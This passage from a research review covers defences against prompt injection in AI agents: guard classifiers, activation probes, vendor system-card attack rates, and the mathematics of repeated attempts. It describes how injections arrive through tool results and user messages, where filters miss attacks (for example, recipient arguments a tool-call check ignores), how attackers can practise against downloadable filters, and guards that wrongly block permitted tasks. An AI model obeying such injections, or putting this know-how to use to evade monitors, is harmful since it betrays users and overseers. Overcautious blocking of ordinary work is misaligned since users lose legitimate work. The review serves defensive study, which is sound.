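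*StepGuard* tries to prevent this error through its training data. An automatic generator creates a conversation in which the agent takes a harmful action, then returns to the moment just before that action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. All three versions have the same history, so the guard can't succeed in training by flagging every conversation that contains an injection. The generator also writes ordinary tasks that use the same tools, to keep the guard from treating a particular tool as a sign of danger.

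The resulting guard has 4 billion parameters and scored an F1 of 93.0% on the AgentDojo cases. After the first round of training, it still flagged too many safe actions, so the next round gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard classified less accurately. This weighting raised the agent's task completion on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7% compared with the same training without it, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

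### Action checks in the user and tool channels

When StepGuard checked a Qwen3.6 agent's actions on AgentDyn, 9.3% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 66.7% of its tasks when there was no attack. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% and task completion by only 2.8 percentage points.

StepGuard reduced completion of harmless tasks much more when the threat came from the user. On AgentHarm, it lowered the agent's score on malicious tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. This fits the explanation that a guard has less evidence to judge by when the request itself may be malicious.

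Mou and colleagues also ran agents on Agent Security Bench with the attack either appended to the user's message or hidden in a tool result. Their test comes closer than the earlier studies to comparing how the same filter performs on the two channels. The table gives the results for a GPT-4o agent, where "Tasks" is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | ASR, user message | ASR, tool result | Tasks, user message | Tasks, tool result |
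|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 80.0% | 12.5% | 48.0% |
| LlamaFirewall | 33.3% | 19.3% | 10.8% | 45.4% |
| TS-Guard, stops the agent | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 46.6% |
| TS-Guard, explains the problem to the agent | 6.8% | 6.2% | 18.9% | 49.0% |

TS-Guard worked about equally well in both channels, presumably because it checks the proposed call as well as the text that prompted it. LlamaFirewall let through more attacks in user messages. Its alignment check treats the user's message as the goal, and a direct injection makes the attacker's instruction part of that goal. But with a Qwen2.5 agent, LlamaFirewall's two rates were nearly the same (24.2% and 22.8%), so this explanation is uncertain.

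The last two rows use the same guard and differ only in what happens after it raises an alarm. The agent completed more of the user's tasks when it received the guard's explanation than when the software ended the run, especially when the attack was in the user's message. On AgentDojo, it completed 42.8% of tasks with feedback and 20.8% when the run was ended, with an ASR of about 1% either way. Both agents in these tests are old, and TS-Guard was trained on some of Agent Security Bench's scenarios, so the low ASRs may not carry over to newer products.

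### Separate classifiers for user messages and tool results

Another approach is to give each channel its own filter. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe a system from Oracle with three classifiers. All three run on the same 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, but with different prompts and inputs:

- The user-message classifier receives only the latest user message. It looks for attempts to override instructions, reveal hidden prompts or weaken safety rules, and blocks them.
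- The tool-result classifier receives recent tool results together with the latest user message. It blocks text that gives the agent a live instruction, but should allow quotations, ordinary source material and receipts for completed actions.
- The tool-call classifier receives the earlier conversation and the proposed call. It asks the user for confirmation if the call doesn't fit the request. It skips calls that the developer has marked as read-only.

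In the example, the tool-result classifier has enough information to treat the sentence about Anna differently in the two conversations. But the tool-call classifier would probably miss a false address for Anna, because its prompt leaves out the proposed call's arguments, including the recipient. Kachuee and colleagues say this classifier checks whether the type of action fits the request, not whether the destination is right.

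MAS-Guard has a second layer for systems with several agents. The developer describes each agent's role, what it may send and whom it may contact. The software then checks messages against these descriptions. Across six benchmarks, the full system cut the average ASR from 27.1% to 4.8% for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. Results were similar for agents based on Muse Glimmer and Grok 4.3, with final ASRs of 4.2% and 8.8%.

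The three classifiers together reduced the GPT-5.6 Terra agent's attack success rate to 7.8%, but these figures don't show whether keeping the classifiers separate helps. Kachuee and colleagues switched whole layers on and off, and didn't test one shared classifier for both channels or a tool-result classifier without the user's message.

One benchmark offers indirect evidence that reading the user's request helps a filter. In OverThink, a retrieved document tells the agent to solve an unrelated exercise, which wastes computing time. MAS-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 34.5% to zero, while the rate with LlamaFirewall was 35.4%. The exercise contains no override language, but it is obviously irrelevant to the user's question. However, MAS-Guard's classifier is also far larger than Prompt Guard, and marking outside text as untrusted in the prompt, without any filter, reduced the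 rate to 0.7%.

Kachuee and colleagues also compared MAS-Guard with TS-Guard on authorised actions that look risky. In one case, the user asked the agent to get department names from an employee database and email them to an internal audit address. MAS-Guard allowed the email, but TS-Guard blocked the workflow. They chose this example because some defences failed on it, but results on the benchmark it came from follow the same pattern. The GPT-5.6 Terra agent completed 65.2% of the harmless tasks without a guard, 61.6% with MAS-Guard and 40.4% with TS-Guard.

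The comparison favours MAS-Guard because it had rules written for each benchmark, while TS-Guard ran with its general settings. It still suggests that TS-Guard's false-positive rate may be higher in other applications than the 7% measured on the AgentDojo cases.

### Probes that learned the timing of an attack

A probe on a model's hidden state could use the request without running a second LLM, because that state depends on the whole conversation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes on six open models running AgentDojo tasks. They define an injection as an instruction for the agent to do something the user didn't request, so a reminder for a human reader to bring a laptop to a meeting doesn't count.

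Researchers usually train these probes on recordings of attacked agents, using moments when the agent has just read an injection as positive examples and other moments from the same runs as negative examples. But injections in AgentDojo appear at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer, so a probe can separate the two groups by position and length without recognising the injection.

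Kale and Vishwanath tested this with a simple classifier that had no access to the model or the words. It used only seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. On the usual test, its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications used for training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so their near-perfect results were weak evidence that they detected injections.

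To expose the shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with harmless cases from the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" comes from a run without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, including the claim that it is an important message, but contains a harmless notice. They then trained new probes with clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks added to the training data. The table gives the share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5, taking the median across the six models.

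| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction to a human reader (harmless) | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probes also used a slightly different training method, but the improvement came mostly from the data. Probes trained with the new method on the old data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. The position of the harmless examples in the conversation also mattered. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless examples from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%.

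The new probes caught far fewer plain-text attacks in new applications at this threshold. They did better when Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In new applications, they then flagged 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 80% for the standard probes. In familiar applications, the figures were 95% and 79%.

The same training data helped a simple text classifier that received only the latest tool output. In familiar applications, the share of look-alikes it flagged fell from 81% to 4%. The classifier separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did, but its threshold worked poorly in new applications, where it caught only 38% of successful attacks.

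AgentDojo's attacks are therefore often recognisable without the user's request, perhaps partly because the benchmark reuses the same attacker accounts. Kale and Vishwanath's test cases changed the tool output and kept the request the same. Testing whether a probe can solve the problem of the report for Anna would require cases with the same tool output and different requests.

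## Developers' own filters and repeated attempts

Anyone can download most of the filters tested so far. Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own protections inside their products, where outside researchers can't easily test them separately from the model. The main evidence on these protections comes from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish alongside new models. Anthropic's are the most useful because some give attack success rates with and without its added safeguards, and after different numbers of attempts.

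### Coding, browser and computer-use agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model resisted prompt injections about as well as Opus 5, or better, in every test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The smaller Haiku 5.5 followed in October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in graphical computer use, where an agent operates programs through the screen as a person would.

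Anthropic ran most of the Haiku 5.5 tests without its production safeguards, so the results mainly show how many attacks a filter would still have to stop. Some older models have figures both with and without the safeguards. The technology outlet VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures below from Anthropic's February 2026 card and the Opus 4.8 figures from the May card.

| Agent | Model | What the rate measures | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
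|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | Success within 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Share of attempts that succeed | 31.5% | 0.5% |

No attacks succeeded against the model in the coding test, so a filter could only have added false alarms there. In computer use, the same model had a very high rate of successful attacks, and an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded even when the agent had safeguards. A company that reported only the coding result would badly mislead customers about the risk.

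Rates from different cards aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changes its tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's personal summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives that model's browser result without safeguards as 1 success in 148. In the later browser test for Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 5.9% of attempts. The newer test was probably harder, so the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't mean that Anthropic's models were getting worse. The older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% in the same test.

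The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, the 95% upper limit. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, so a developer who uses the model in a different browser agent may not get the same protection.

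### How much of the protection comes from a filter

The safeguards in these comparisons may include more than a filter. For example, Anthropic's classifiers for computer-use screenshots steer Claude to ask the user before it acts. A lower attack success rate could therefore reflect how well the classifier detects injections, how Claude and the user respond when it flags one, or both.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a new classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run, and an open-source sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. If a product used both, a single rate "with safeguards" would reflect their combined effect. To isolate the classifier's effect, Anthropic would need to test the product with only the classifier switched off.

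"Safeguards" can also mean protections that have little to do with injections. Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards restrict what users can ask for, so they wouldn't necessarily stop an indirect injection.

The best evidence that added safeguards can make a large difference comes from Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Anthropic tested four models with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. It compared results without added safeguards, with an old set, and with an improved set.

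| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards prevented 5% to 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the improved ones prevented 80% to 86%. Since the models stayed the same, the improvement must come from the safeguards. For Opus 4.5, updating the safeguards lowered the attack success rate by 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 did without safeguards.

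These appear to be rates per attempt, since Anthropic reports about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each bar in its chart. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, which suggests only 20 to 30 environments. A rate of 1.4% would mean roughly 30 to 45 successes. A persistent attacker could succeed in most environments if those successes were spread out, but in only one if they all happened there.

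These figures don't measure how many ordinary tasks the safeguards interrupted. A developer's own filter could withhold information the agent needs, as the released filters did on AgentDojo.

### Figures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent, described a separate injection monitor that watched the agent's screen for suspicious content and could pause the task. OpenAI's more recent figures are harder to use for judging a filter because they give a single robustness score.

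OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. VentureBeat gives the score as 0.963, so presumably about 3.7% of the attacks succeeded. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. The failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, which means attacks in outside content succeeded almost 300 times as often as attacks from the user. The two tests presumably used different attacks as well as different channels. Neither score separates the model's own resistance from the effect of any filter.

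A high score on known attacks is also weak evidence of protection against an attacker who can try again. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The table gives the rates that security expert Bruce Schneier published in July in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
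|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.5 resisted about 96% of the known attacks in OpenAI's test, but attackers defeated it in about a fifth of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests used different attacks, so both results can be correct.

VentureBeat reports that Google published no equivalent figures, so the available figures for its models come from outside tests. On the ART benchmark, the attack success rate for Gemini models reached 75.6% after 100 attempts, according to hugobowne. An earlier comparison in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates as high as 92% for a group of models that includes Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. These results suggest that a filter would have many attacks to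 stop in an agent based on one of those models, but they don't measure how well Google's own filters would stop them.

### Why a low rate on one attempt can mislead

An attacker who fails once can send another email or edit the web page. The calculation is the same as for false alarms over several tool results. With k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

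P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model resists 99.9% of attempts (p = 0.1%), the chance that an attacker who tries 100 times (k = 100) succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many users. Someone who sends an injection to 100,000 users, each with an agent that obeys 0.1% of the time, can expect about 100 successes. The expected number is the same if the attempts are correlated, but the outcome would be less predictable.

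Measured rates after many attempts are usually lower than the formula predicts. The table compares the two, using the rates reported by The Decoder, VentureBeat and Schneier. The Opus 4.6 row is for computer use without safeguards, and the others are for Gray Swan's benchmarks.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
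| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The main reason is probably that some cases are much easier to attack than others. If pᵢ is the success rate per attempt in case i, the average over N cases is

A(k) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose an attack never works in 95% of cases and works on 2% of attempts in the other 5%. The average rate per attempt is 0.1%, the same as before. But after 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds in only 4.3% of cases instead of 9.5%, because many of the later attempts go to cases where nothing works.

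The Opus 4.5 results fit this explanation. After ten attempts, the attackers had failed in 66.4% of cases. Over the next 90 attempts, they succeeded in 44% of those cases, or about 0.65% per attempt, which is about a seventh of the 4.7% rate on the first attempt.

Mythos Preview is close to the worked example. hugobowne reports a rate of 4.8% after 100 attempts but gives the one-attempt rate as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another. The formula predicts 9.5% from the lower figure and 45% from the higher one, both well above the measured rate.

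Repeated attempts may also be too similar to count as independent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that automated attack tools tend to reuse a trick once it works. A hundred versions of one trick help the attacker less than a hundred different attacks would.

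However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. A company therefore can't use the formula and a one-attempt rate to calculate a worst case. It has to test against attackers who revise their attacks, and report how many attempts they had.

### What a filter adds against a persistent attacker

If a filter misses a share m of the attacks that would have worked on the model, the success rate per attempt falls from p to mp. An attacker then needs about 1/m times as many attempts for the same chance of success, or about ten times as many if the filter misses 10%.

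How much a filter helps against repeated attempts depends on how vulnerable the model is. If each attempt succeeds 17.8% of the time without a filter, a filter that misses 10% of attacks lowers that rate to 1.78%. But over 200 independent attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the rate without a filter is 0.1%, a filter that misses 20% lowers the chance of success over 100 attempts from 9.5% to 2.0%, so most of the filter's benefit remains.

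The number of attempts may partly explain why Anthropic's safeguards looked so much weaker in computer use than in the browser. They removed 98% of successful attempts against Opus 4.8's browser agent, but only 27% of the successes within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6's computer-use agent. The safeguards and the tests also differed.

A filter can also help by revealing that someone is attacking. If it has an independent 80% chance of flagging each attempt, an attacker has less than a 1% chance of making three attempts without an alarm, and the operator could block the sender after the first alarm. This only works if the operator can tell real alarms from false ones. It also doesn't work if the attacker practises elsewhere. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test texts against it privately, so an operator might see only the final version of an attack. Anthropic's private classifiers make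 this harder, although an attacker could still practise through a customer account.

These calculations assume that the filter's miss rate stays the same, but an attacker can look for texts it misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that determined attackers defeated several released filters in most trials.

Later evaluations have shown that training can make models much harder to attack, even when attackers adapt. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team built PIPETTE, a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques, then trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Help Net Security reports that off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against two small models trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to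 10% of 40 cases. The team had chosen those cases because simple attacks had already worked in them against an unprotected model.

The difference between 0.5% and 10% shows how much a fixed list of attacks can understate the risk, although some of that difference comes from the harder set of cases. With no attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B model completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before training. Under one of the fixed attacks, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the user's tasks.

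The same research suggests a risk for companies that train filters on attacks they have collected. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282, but the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. Under the worst of three new attacks, it failed in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 for the other model. The sample is small, but the researchers found the same pattern in three of four setups. A filter trained on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks could have the same weakness, so the number of attacks in its training data is a poor guide to how it would handle a new one.
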